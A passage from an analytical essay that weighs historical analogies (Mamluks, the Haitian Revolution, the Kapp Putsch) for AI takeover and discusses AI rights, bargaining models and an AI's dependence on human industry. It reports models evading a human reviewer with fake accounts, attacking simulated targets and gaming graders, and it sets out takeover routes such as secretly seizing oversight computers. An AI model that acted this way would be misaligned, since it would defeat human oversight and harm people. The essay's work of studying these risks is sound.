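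AISI's researchers then replayed the episode in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies acted similarly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that behaved this way more often than two of its predecessors.

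Newer Claude models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. The o3 results are a reason to take the second explanation seriously, because a model optimizing for a high score has the most reason to behave well when there are signs that it is being scored.

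The July incident shows a habit of getting around obstacles. In 2015 Pinker asked whether an AI would deliberately disable its safeguards, and added, "Why would it want to?" Mythos 5 tried, unsuccessfully, to get around a human reviewer because the reviewer was keeping it from finishing its task. This is a small instance of what Omohundro predicted, since the agent sought false identities, allies and concealment only because they were useful. Nothing suggests that it wanted influence for any purpose beyond the exercise. The incident therefore doesn't narrow the gap Thorstad identified between seeking some power and disempowering humanity.

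### Motive or opportunity?

The conquistador argument is about opportunity, so it doesn't depend on Cortés's motives. The Tlaxcalans who joined him had to judge his strength and his promises, and their choice would have been much the same if he had wanted the gold for charity. Pinker's objection therefore doesn't undermine the conquest as an existence proof, or most of the mechanisms in the analogy. It also doesn't apply to an AI-enabled coup, where the person using the AI is the one who wants power.

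Anyone who uses the analogy to predict that AIs *will* attempt a takeover needs to show that they would have a motive. History can't establish this, because how often generals rebel depends on what generals want. The motive doesn't have to resemble a human one. It could be grievance, which drove many slave revolts, but a lasting goal that cooperation leaves unsatisfied would be enough. Having motives unlike ours doesn't in itself make an AI dangerous, either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith 2025) argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with quite alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

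Motives also affect how often attempts succeed, so the success rate of coups may not carry over to AI takeover. About half of recorded coup attempts succeed, but plotters choose when to act. Agents with the original values in the worked example would try only when they thought their chance was above 60%, so if they judged it accurately, most of their attempts would succeed. Agents with little to lose from failure would try at 20% and fail much more often, and their failures would give people some warning. An AI that dreaded failure and could wait might make no attempt until it was almost sure to win. Few AIs can wait long at present, because their developers usually replace them within a year or so.

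## What do slave revolts show about AIs turning on their makers?

Developers own their AIs, put them to work without pay and delete them when better ones are available. A person in that position would have an obvious reason to rebel, and writers have imagined machines rebelling for as long as the word "robot" has existed. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek introduced the word in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). It comes from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords.

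Čapek's robots have artificial flesh and look human. A factory sells them all over the world, first as workers and then as soldiers, and they eventually kill everyone except one builder. The play offers two explanations for the revolt. One is that a scientist at the factory secretly made some robots more irritable, though only a few hundred, because the director's wife hoped that robots would hate people less if they were more human. Another character blames the number of robots, which the factory kept making because customers kept ordering them. The robots' leader wants more than freedom. He says he wants to be master over people.

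A modern version of the argument is roughly that an AI with human-like abilities would have a claim to moral consideration similar to a human's, and would know it. Companies would build such AIs mainly to own them, because a machine that needed wages and time off would be much less commercially appealing. The AIs would therefore be slaves, and they would revolt for the reasons human slaves did. Developers could try to build AIs that don't mind being owned, but the attempt might fail, and many people would think it wrong to create willing slaves. Treating AIs as free employees would avoid both problems but remove much of the reason for building them.

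### The Mamluks

The Mamluks may be the closest historical match for a servant trained to obey who then seizes power. They were soldiers whom Muslim rulers bought as boys, and they took over Egypt in 1250. The Substack essay *al-Mamluk Takeover* presents their takeover as a medieval failure of AI alignment.

Muslim rulers began buying boys to train as slave soldiers, or Mamluks, in the ninth century because tribal allies had loyalties of their own. The boys, mostly Turkic pagans, spent 10 to 15 years learning warfare, administration and Arabic, and converted to Islam. Their owner then freed them and granted them income from land. They were kept from building up family power because their sons, as freeborn Muslims, could not become Mamluks, and their land went back to the state when they died.

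Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, distrusted his relatives. He bought about a thousand of these boys and housed them on an island in the Nile. In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and al-Salih died that November. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, hid his death with the help of a eunuch official and the army's commanders. The Mamluks defeated the crusaders and captured Louis a few months later. (The essay has them win while the sultan lay dying in Cairo, but he was already dead, and he had died in camp.)

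Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived to claim the throne. He favoured his own followers and threatened to purge his father's senior officers, who killed him on 2 May 1250. The officers made Shajar al-Durr ruler, replaced her with a Mamluk commander, and then added a child from the old dynasty as a figurehead. The Mamluk regime lasted 267 years, during which Mamluks bought and trained the next generation of Mamluks, and a man normally had to have been a slave to reach the highest military ranks.

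Several of the essay's claims don't survive a check against the history:

- **Perfect initial obedience.** Whittaker (2026), in *How Enslaved Warriors Built an Empire and Defeated Mighty Invaders*, also describes the Mamluks before 1250 as loyal enforcers. But in the 860s the caliphs' Turkish soldiers helped to kill or overthrow four caliphs in nine years. Al-Salih himself became sultan because soldiers had deposed his half-brother.
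- **Coordination.** The plotters soon fell out. The new sultan had a leading Mamluk rival murdered in 1254, and many of the dead man's comrades fled to Syria. World History Encyclopedia describes the first decades as a time of rivalry between military households.
- **No dynasties.** One family, that of the sultan Qalawun, held the throne for most of the century after 1279.
- **No export controls.** The essay jokes that nobody thought of restricting the supply of slaves. Popes did forbid Christians to sell them to Egypt, and Genoese merchants went on selling them.

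The essay also calls Mamluk Cairo a "hotspot of human flourishing" and quotes the historian Ibn Khaldun, who thought the Mamluks had saved Islam. They did stop the Mongols in 1260. But Ibn Khaldun later settled in Cairo, where a sultan made him a judge, and Humphreys (2005) gives a more mixed picture, describing the Mamluks as both lavish patrons and tyrannical rulers. When they took over in 1250, a single ruling family lost power, and ordinary Egyptians mostly exchanged one foreign military elite for another.

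The essay is partly a parody, and a footnote tells readers who conclude that using AI is like owning slave-soldiers to "touch grass". But it calls the structural similarities striking, and much of that impression comes from its choice of words:

| Phrase in the essay | What happened | Where the likeness stops |
|---|---|---|
| "updating their reward function" | Al-Salih gave his officers land | Rewards in training change how a model behaves, while land pays men who already want an income |
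| "imminent shut-down" | Turanshah threatened to purge senior officers | The officers certainly wanted to keep their posts and lives, but an AI may not mind being switched off |
| "root access" | A few people hid the sultan's death | They misled other people and did not break into anything |
| "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" | The Mamluks bought and trained more boys | They needed foreign slave traders, while an AI needs only hardware to copy itself |

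The officers who killed Turanshah were former slaves whose owner had freed them years before. They rebelled to protect their jobs as a military elite, not to gain their liberty, so the event fits Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup better than it fits the idea of a slave revolt.

The case does suggest a more specific worry, that an AI might learn to serve whoever is in charge during its training, and that its developers might find out only when new management or a new government takes over. Historians such as David Ayalon have stressed that a Mamluk was loyal to the man who had bought, trained and freed him, and to the comrades who had served the same master. Al-Salih's training may therefore have worked. His men were loyal to him while he lived, but nobody had trained them to be loyal to his son.

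### Revolts that succeeded and revolts that failed

The Haitian Revolution is a much better example of enslaved people overthrowing their owners. Historians usually call it the only slave revolt that founded a state. In 1791 the French colony of Saint-Domingue had about half a million enslaved people, some 30,000 whites and nearly as many free people of colour. The two free groups were already fighting each other over political rights when the enslaved people of the northern plain revolted that August.

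Late in 1791 the rebels' leaders, who were not yet demanding general freedom, offered to send their followers back to the plantations if the authorities freed a few hundred people. The colonial assembly refused. Then France went to war with Britain and Spain. Spain gave the rebels weapons, and in August 1793 a French official who was short of troops declared the enslaved people of the north free. France abolished slavery in all its colonies in February 1794. The rebel general Toussaint Louverture soon left the Spanish side for the French and was running the colony by the end of the decade.

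In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to retake control, and several Black generals submitted to it. They rebelled again after learning that France was restoring slavery on Guadeloupe. Yellow fever killed much of the French army, a new war with Britain cut off its supplies, and Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

Most revolts ended very differently:

| Revolt | The rebels | The masters | Outcome |
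|---|---|---|---|
| Spartacus, Italy, 73–71 BC | Tens of thousands, led by gladiators | Rome's best armies were abroad at first | Rome crushed it in about two years |
| Zanj revolt, Iraq, 869–883 | Many thousands, based in marshes | The caliphate was in turmoil at first | The caliphate recovered and crushed it after 14 years |
| Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804 | Nearly 90% of the population, with many war veterans and foreign arms | Divided among themselves and at war | Independence |
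| Nat Turner's revolt, Virginia, 1831 | A few dozen men | United and at peace | The militia crushed it in about two days |
| Jamaica, 1831–32 | Up to 60,000 people with few guns | Mostly united and at peace | The army crushed it within weeks |

These are famous cases rather than a random sample, but the comparison between Saint-Domingue and Jamaica is useful because enslaved people made up more than 80% of the population in both. Numbers therefore can't explain the different results. The masters of Saint-Domingue were divided and France was at war, which gave the rebels time, weapons and allies. The Zanj also held out for as long as the caliphate was in disorder. (The caliphs' own slave soldiers had caused much of that disorder.)

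AIs that wanted to revolt could probably find similar divisions, such as the rivalry Shulman describes between countries, but having many copies might not be enough by itself.

### Where would an AI's grievance come from?

The people who rose in Saint-Domingue wanted freedom, a wish their owners had tried to suppress but had not created. Most had been born in Africa, many could remember living free, and some had fought in African wars. They suffered terribly, and their owners could sell their families. Even the Mamluks' long training did not erase their ties to their earlier lives. Barquq, who became sultan in 1382, had his father brought to Egypt from the Caucasus.

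An AI has no earlier life to remember, and whatever it wants comes from its training, so being owned wouldn't automatically give it a grievance. The biggest gap in the argument that enslaved AIs would revolt for human reasons is that an AI could have human abilities without human resentments.

An AI might turn on its makers even without a slave's grievances. Language models learn from human writing, including the memoirs of escaped slaves and a century of stories about robot revolts, so a model might learn to act like a rebel even if it has nothing to escape from. Training could also accidentally give an AI a goal that being owned would hinder. The AI would then have a reason to resist without any resentment, an example of instrumental convergence. If AIs can suffer, people have a moral reason to treat them well whether or not they would ever revolt.

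The slave analogy would fit "ems" much better. These are computer emulations of particular human brains, which Robin Hanson has written about at length. An em would remember being a free person and would miss its family, so it would already have reasons to object to being owned.

### Domesticated animals

The economist Bryan Caplan instead compares robots with domesticated animals, which people have bred to be docile. He made the comparison in an October 2016 debate with Hanson on whether robots would eventually dominate the world and leave humans unable to earn wages. Caplan posted his slides at Econlib (2016) and wrote that Hanson had given a 30% chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in the comments that he had meant at most 30%.

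Breeding can make animals docile. In 1959 Soviet researchers began breeding only the tamest foxes from a fur-farm population, and within a few dozen generations most of their foxes sought out human company. AI developers can select much faster and more precisely, since they can test a model on millions of examples and adjust it directly. Domestication is also a closer analogy for AI than slavery in one respect, because it shapes what the animal wants instead of merely restraining it.

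Mark Bahner, one of Caplan's readers, objected that animals have physical limits that computers lack. Nobody can breed a cow with hands or redesign its brain, but engineers can make equivalent changes to machines. This is a good reason to expect AIs to become far more capable than any farm animal, though a very capable AI could still be docile.

AIs' ability to pretend is a bigger problem for the analogy. A fox that snaps at the breeder's hand doesn't know it is being tested, but a model that tracks what its grader rewards, as o3 did, could act tame until nobody was checking. People also rely on being able to control the animals that breeding has failed to tame. Bulls still kill farmers after some ten thousand years of domestication, but people can keep control because a bull can't organise the herd.

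### Would rights remove the reason to revolt?

If AIs might revolt because they have nothing to gain from the existing order, people could give them a stake in it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious, and they point out that corporations already have these rights.

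Their starting point is a game between a misaligned AI of roughly human ability and the humans who own it. Humans want to delete or retrain the AI because its goals differ from theirs, and the AI wants to stop them. Each side can attack or leave the other alone. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans':

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
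| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, it yields 1,000 instead of 0. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion.

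Salib and Goldstein think a law against deleting AIs would be too fragile a remedy. Suppose the law left humans free to exploit the AI but transferred enough value to it that obedience was worth 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to humans. The AI would obey because attacking would bring it only 1,000, and humans would keep to the arrangement because leaving the AI alone would bring them only 3,000. But no transfer would work if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because the AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

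Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Salib and Goldstein rely on a long series of small deals rather than a contract against fighting, which no court would be left to enforce after a breach. If each deal has a payoff of 3 for each side, then after 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Fines could also deter an AI that owned property.

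The model leaves out the risk that trade might stop. If each round has a chance *q* of being the last, the expected number of rounds is 1/*q*, and trade is worth 3/*q* on average. That beats the 5,000 from attacking only if *q* is below 0.06%. At 0.1%, trade is worth only 3,000, so attacking is better. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more rounds were needed, but above that threshold no number of rounds is enough. They describe their figures as schematic, and larger deals would raise the threshold. Still, rapid AI progress could make both sides doubt that trade would last.

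Even if peace would leave both humans and AIs better off, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein accept this and think that giving AIs legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 50 repairs in an hour, and a person can produce one design or two repairs. The AI gives up two designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a design, so both gain if the AI buys repairs for one design each. The principle doesn't guarantee that the person will earn enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the gains could disappear if AIs were short of something humans need to survive,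 such as energy, and that rights would not restrain an AI strong enough to win while losing almost nothing.

To keep AIs from reaching that point, they would deny AIs any right to self-improvement, reproduction or full privacy. *Consider granting AIs freedom* goes further. It proposes giving AIs the autonomy they ask for and, as a long-term aim, many of the rights of adult humans, though it admits that this appears risky.

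The history of slavery offers some support for bargaining. Roman owners commonly let slaves build up savings and buy their freedom, which gave many of them a reason to cooperate. In Saint-Domingue, the French offer of freedom helped win over Toussaint after force had failed. But these offers worked because the people who received them wanted to be free. An AI with a different goal, such as a higher score from its grader, might not care about owning property.

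*The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs covered by property law would have reason to protect it for everyone, since an AI that helped to expropriate humans might be expropriated next. But history suggests that a group can respect property among its own members while taking everyone else's. European settlers in North America, for example, respected each other's titles to land they had taken from Indigenous people.

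### Bargains that neither side can trust

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers why AIs and humans might fight even though peace would leave more for both. He uses the bargaining model of war, which political scientists developed to explain wars between states. In the model, two sides divide a pot of resources worth 1, and a war would destroy a share *d* of it. If the AIs' chance of winning is *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to them and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans. With *p* at 50% and *d* at 20%, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so both would prefer any deal that gave the AIs between 40% and 60% of the pot to war.

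Deals can fail because the sides disagree about who would win. Goldstein expects this to be common, since AI abilities are hard to measure and there have been no wars between humans and AIs to learn from. He also thinks many people will assume AIs will always be docile slaves. If humans in the example believed they had a 95% chance of winning, they would value war at 0.76 and offer the AIs at most 0.24. The AIs would hold out for 0.4, so there would be no deal. The planters who rejected the rebels' modest offer in 1791 made much the same mistake.

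A deal can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Suppose the pot is available twice, now and later, and whoever wins a war now keeps the 0.8 that is left of it each time. The AIs have a 10% chance of winning a war today but would have a 95% chance later. War today is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to humans in each period, or 1.44 in total. If humans wait, the AIs will be able to demand at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 of the later pot, leaving humans at most 0.24. Even if the AIs gave up the whole pot today, humans would get at most 1.24 from peace, so they do better by attacking now, which gives AIs that foresee this a reason to strike first.

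Turanshah and his father's officers were in a similar position. The officers had just won a war and were stronger than ever, so the new sultan had reason to remove them quickly. They had reason to kill him first, and neither side could have made a promise the other would believe.

The Maroons, communities of escaped slaves in Jamaica's mountains, show that a promise of freedom can hold for a long time. Britain failed to defeat them and in 1739 recognised their freedom and their land. In return, the Maroons agreed to hand over later runaways, and they helped Britain suppress a major revolt in 1760. But after a war with one Maroon town in 1795–96, the governor deported its people to Nova Scotia, although a British general had promised they could stay in Jamaica. The treaty had lasted while Britain needed the Maroons' help and found them expensive to fight.

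Goldstein's remedies include limiting how fast AI abilities grow, measuring them better, trading with AIs and giving them a place in democratic politics. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that a conflict might stay a limited dispute over borders. He would also build AIs on many different designs to make it harder for them to act together.

An off-switch is particularly hard to bargain over, because an AI that accepts one gives up much of its power to enforce the rest of the deal. Some critics of AI rights worry instead that rights would make an off-switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances one person's rights against another's and poses no substantive obstacle to an off-switch for AIs with rights. That answers the legal worry but doesn't give an AI a reason to accept an off-switch. *How Should the Law Treat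 Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanent harm, whereas a human prisoner never gets the lost years back. An AI might therefore accept a pause more easily than deletion, provided it expected someone to switch it on again and its goal could wait.

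## Is capturing a state comparable to doing without human civilization?

An AI that killed everyone would have nobody left to restart it or run the power stations. Human usurpers rarely face this problem. On the night the Bolsheviks took the Winter Palace, Petrograd's trams were running and its theatres were open. The Bolsheviks had seized a government, but other people kept baking bread and shovelling coal. The conquistadors and the Mamluks also took over societies that could already feed, arm and administer themselves.

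Critics therefore object that past takeovers show how to capture a civilisation, but an AI that removed humans would have to replace one. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post from AI Impacts, makes this objection from material needs most plainly (TAI stands for transformative AI). It responds to Yudkowsky's statement that losing to a superintelligence could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The post replies that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself.

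Such a victory has a low *S* in the earlier inequality about an AI's incentives. If winning means running for a few weeks until the grid fails, it might be worth 10 to the AI instead of 100. Cooperating was worth 60, so the AI would not attack even if it were certain to win.

### What an AI runs on

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That averages about 55 gigawatts, roughly the output of 55 large nuclear reactors running continuously. It was 1.7% of world consumption, which the agency put at 28,600 terawatt-hours in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Maintaining that supply takes people to deliver fuel, replace transformers and balance the grid. AI data centres make balancing harder because their load can swing by more than half their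 capacity within a second. If the people doing this work vanished, most grids would probably fail within days, though some solar farms with batteries might last much longer.

Chips wear out too. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs, the processors that run most AI, last about five to seven years. An AI could probably use them for longer, because owners often retire working chips when newer ones are cheaper to run. Eventually it would need replacements. Making them requires mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and etching circuits onto the wafers. Etching the most advanced chips depends on one Dutch company, ASML, which TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* identifies as the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. ASML has more than 44,000 employees and buys from 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

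Money can't expand this system quickly. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and they still can't get all the chips they want. An AI that stole a fortune would face the same shortage. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, quotes C.C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, admitting that demand had outstripped the company's supply. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reports that demand for ASML's machines should exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and that customers are keen to secure orders for 2030. The IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory used by AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

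Much of the knowledge needed to make chips exists only in the heads of engineers. The journalist Timothy B. Lee raised this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra, the researcher whose figures Karnofsky used. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra gave two reasons why AIs might do better. Companies will have a financial motive to train AIs on these jobs, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

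An AI would also need a way to do physical work without people. In the debate, Cotra said that companies were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that the robots were not yet very useful. She thinks this is mostly because their software isn't good enough, so better AI could make the same robots much more capable. Lee is more doubtful about the hardware. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and human bodies repair themselves and can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and break down after a few days. He also pointed to a company whose delivery robots worked well on pavements six years earlier and needed no major hardware breakthrough, but still aren't everywhere.

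Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Suppose that factories make 10,000 capable humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They would have made about 10 million after ten years and 41 million after twelve. If each robot replaced one worker and none wore out, robots could replace those people in a little over a decade. Both assumptions are crude, since robots can work at night but also break, and specialised machines will do many of the jobs.

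Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. She thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

### Three different outcomes

The objection is strong against some versions of AI takeover and almost irrelevant to others. An AI could rule through a working human society, rule while gradually replacing human labour, or survive with no humans at all.

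| Outcome | What the AI still needs from people | Closest human cases |
|---|---|---|
| It rules through a working human society | Nearly all physical work | Most coups, the Bolsheviks, Pizarro's puppet emperors |
| It rules while replacing human labour | Less each year | Soviet use of German engineers, landlords who replaced tenants with sheep |
| It survives without humans | Nothing | None, though some settlers did without the people they displaced |

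The historical analogy fits an AI that rules through a human society about as well as it fits any AI takeover. Shulman's definition of takeover requires the AI to overthrow governments, but not to run mines. Cotra also thinks it plausible that AIs could firmly control the world while humans still did essential physical jobs. Like Pizarro, who ruled through puppet emperors, an AI in that position would need existing officials to keep giving orders and people to keep following them.

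Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* shows how easily extinction and takeover get confused. Its author, Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND, led a team that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that an AI would need a goal that included extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human support. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* answers that people would probably not regain control once they had lost it, so the AI could take as long as it liked to learn to do without them. If that is right, Vermeer's last condition would delay extinction but not prevent a takeover.

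Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* includes the argument that a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of people, because they already spend their working lives building server farms, chip factories and power supplies for AI. This is a good reason for an AI to keep people, but only until robots can do the same work more cheaply.

### Replacing people job by job

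The plan in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* to rule through a human proxy also offers an answer to the objection, because a dictator could order his subjects to build whatever the AI needed to survive without them. The post calls humanity the AI's "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

Dictators have a mixed record of getting what they order. Stalin got the atomic bomb, with help from spies and German scientists. In 1958 Mao ordered Chinese villages to make steel in backyard furnaces, and much of the steel was useless. Officials also reported harvests that did not exist, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. An AI could supply the technical knowledge that the villagers lacked, and with enough surveillance it could check the harvests itself. But no country makes advanced chips alone. Although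 China's government has spent heavily on its own chip industry, ASML was still the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in 2025. A dictator who controlled only one country would have to keep trading with the others or conquer them.

An AI could also use human experts until it no longer needed them. In October 1946 the Soviet Union rounded up more than 2,000 German specialists, many of them experts in rockets and aircraft, and moved them east along with their equipment, which was not enough without people who knew how to use it. Most of the Germans went home during the 1950s, after Soviet engineers had learned what they could. AI Impacts thinks this strategy would be hard for an AI, because the relevant people live all over the world and the AI would have to persuade or coerce nearly all of them.

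The dependence would shrink in stages. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, suggests three milestones for any sector of the economy:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce at least something with no humans involved.
- **Parity:** removing the machines would slow the sector down more than removing the humans would.
- **Supremacy:** the sector would produce more without humans.

Farming has not even reached adequacy. Tractors have made farmers much more productive, but if nobody could work on a farm, the harvest would still be zero. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may already have reached it unnoticed, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely do it. AI production, which includes the mines, chip factories and power plants, is further behind. An AI that took over before production reached adequacy would have to keep people alive and working.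 If it took over between adequacy and supremacy, removing people would reduce its output, but it would survive.

Lee accepts that an AI might run a whole society before robots could replace people, with workers wearing cameras and following instructions through earpieces. Luisa Rodriguez reports a similar idea from Kokotajlo, who imagines superintelligences coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Such coaching would reduce the need for human expertise much sooner than the need for physical labor. Lee thinks the AI would still need tens of millions of people, because even if robots do 99% of a job, someone has to be nearby for the rest, such as when a machine jams at a mine in Chile.

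### What if people build it first?

Shulman's main reply is that the AI might not have to build anything. In the interview with Patel, he described a world in which AIs have secretly taken control of the computers that people use to supervise them. Because everything appears to be going well, companies build more chip factories, robots and power plants for profit, and governments join in because they fear falling behind their rivals. When the automated militaries stop obeying orders, the AIs take over an automated industry that already exists, much as the Bolsheviks took over the railways.

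This also weakens one of AI Impacts' best arguments. The post says that an AI could not trust its survival to untested skills, so it would have to practise making chips and running a grid before it killed anyone. People would notice this practice far more easily than lies about its goals. But they would not find it suspicious if they had asked for automated chip factories. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* made the same point about an AI that could persuade anyone of anything but couldn't yet run a civilisation. It would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the spread of robots and then take over. The commenter added that, apart from the takeover, the same things would probably happen if alignment really were solved.

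But waiting is risky for the AI. Shulman notes that people might uncover the plot, and that newer AIs might replace the ones that were waiting. Some AIs might therefore act early, while they still needed human workers. He thinks the supply chain would limit them in that case, because there are only so many giant server farms, and people can find and destroy them. He thinks governments could provide more protection by acting beforehand. Because so few companies make the essential equipment, regulators could use controls on those companies to slow a reckless race before the industry can run without people.

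Shulman's scenario also assumes that people will keep automating until no jobs are left. Lee doubts this, because it is often cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and pay someone to carry parts to it. If he is right, commercial pressure would automate most of the economy but leave people in many small, essential roles. An AI that wanted to get rid of them would have to pay for the remaining automation itself, which would be harder to justify to shareholders.

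### A seed that could regrow the rest

Shulman also replies that an AI might not need the whole economy. With much better technology, it might fit enough equipment into a few remote sites to make the tools that make more tools. He compares this to replacing a library with dense digital storage. The equipment could be worse than today's specialised factories as long as it made parts faster than they wore out.

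Suppose the seed loses a fraction *δ* of its equipment each year and builds new equipment equal to a fraction *g* of what it has. After *t* years its size has multiplied by

(1 + *g* − *δ*)^*t*.

If *δ* is 20% and *g* is 50%, the seed grows a thousandfold in about 26 years. If *g* is only 15%, it shrinks by 5% a year and eventually dies. The formula also holds only if the seed can make every part it needs. A seed that could make only 99% of its parts would stop growing when it ran out of the other 1%, unless it could find a substitute.

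Defenders of this idea sometimes start by imagining that everyone is dead except one human-level AI on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. It needs no grid, and it could scavenge chips and panels from the ruins to run more copies and build more robots. An abandoned civilisation contains a huge number of spare parts, which would keep it supplied for a while. But the AI might not fit on one chip. Shulman gives the example of a model whose weights take up 80 terabytes. Just holding those weights would take 500 to 1,000 chips working together, each with 80 to 160 gigabytes of fast memory. He expects that AIs could squeeze many of their abilities into smaller models, but would lose some.

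Shulman calls the seed "a very extreme technological demand" and says that with current technology it would have to be very large. Engineered biological machines might make it easier, because living things already copy themselves from common materials, though nobody knows whether an AI could design suitable ones. One reader of the AI Impacts post argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely have made itself independent first. This is probably true of a competent superintelligence. But the same reader added that current AIs fail in very inhuman ways, and another worried about a weaker system that attacks without considering the consequences and then finds that no one is left to make repairs. The objection from material needs would apply to that AI, but the AI's eventual failure would not undo the harm it had done.

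No conqueror has ever survived without other people, so history has no real precedent for an AI doing without human civilization. The nearest cases are settlers who did without the people whose land they took. British colonists in Tasmania wanted pasture for sheep and had little use for Aboriginal labour. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when the British arrived in 1803. By 1835, after war and disease, the authorities had removed most of the survivors, around 200 people, to a smaller island. Their descendants still live in Tasmania. But the colonists had convict labour and tools shipped from Britain, while an AI without humans would have no outside society to supply it.

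### The same need has protected people

Patel remarked to Shulman that conquerors usually don't kill everyone, because much of a region's value is its population. Tasmania was an exception consistent with this explanation, since the settlers there valued the land far more than the people. Even unarmed subjects have had some power over rulers who needed them.

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The army declined to fire on them and the elected government fled, so by Singh's theory the plotters had done the hard part. But perhaps 12 million workers went on strike, senior civil servants refused to take orders, and the central bank would not give Kapp any money. He gave up after four days.

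The Bolsheviks had a similar problem for longer. Staff at the State Bank refused to release funds to them for weeks. During the civil war the government took grain from the peasants by force, so the peasants sowed less. By 1921 the Bolsheviks had largely won the war, but they still depended on the peasants for food. Facing revolts and a famine, Lenin replaced the seizures with a tax and let peasants sell what was left.

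Davidson draws the same lesson from Ghana in the AXRP interview. He says a junta there became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic government, because soldiers could not run the country without everyone else's cooperation. He gives no date, but the description best fits the late 1970s. Lawyers, doctors and other professionals went on strike in 1977 to demand that the military government resign, and prices more than doubled that year. The government promised civilian rule, but junior soldiers led by Jerry Rawlings overthrew the generals in June 1979. They let the planned election go ahead and handed over to an elected president that September. This protection lasted only until the end of 1981, when Rawlings seized power again. He kept it for 19 years, the last eight as an elected president.

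Davidson thinks powerful AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who refuse to cooperate. He adds that leaders who dismantle democracy today need many helpers, so they can't be fully open about grabbing power and have to offer a cause supporters can believe in. A leader with obedient AI systems would have less need to justify the power grab.

Something similar happened in the Scottish Highlands when landlords stopped needing their tenants. Around 1800, many landlords made money from kelp, a seaweed that tenants gathered and burned for ash used in soap and glass. When tenants began leaving for North America, landlords supported an 1803 law that made the voyage more expensive. After the price of kelp collapsed in the 1820s, sheep became more profitable than tenants. Landlords then evicted thousands of tenants, and some landlords paid for them to travel to Canada. The landlords'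 need for labor had kept tenants on the land, partly against their will.

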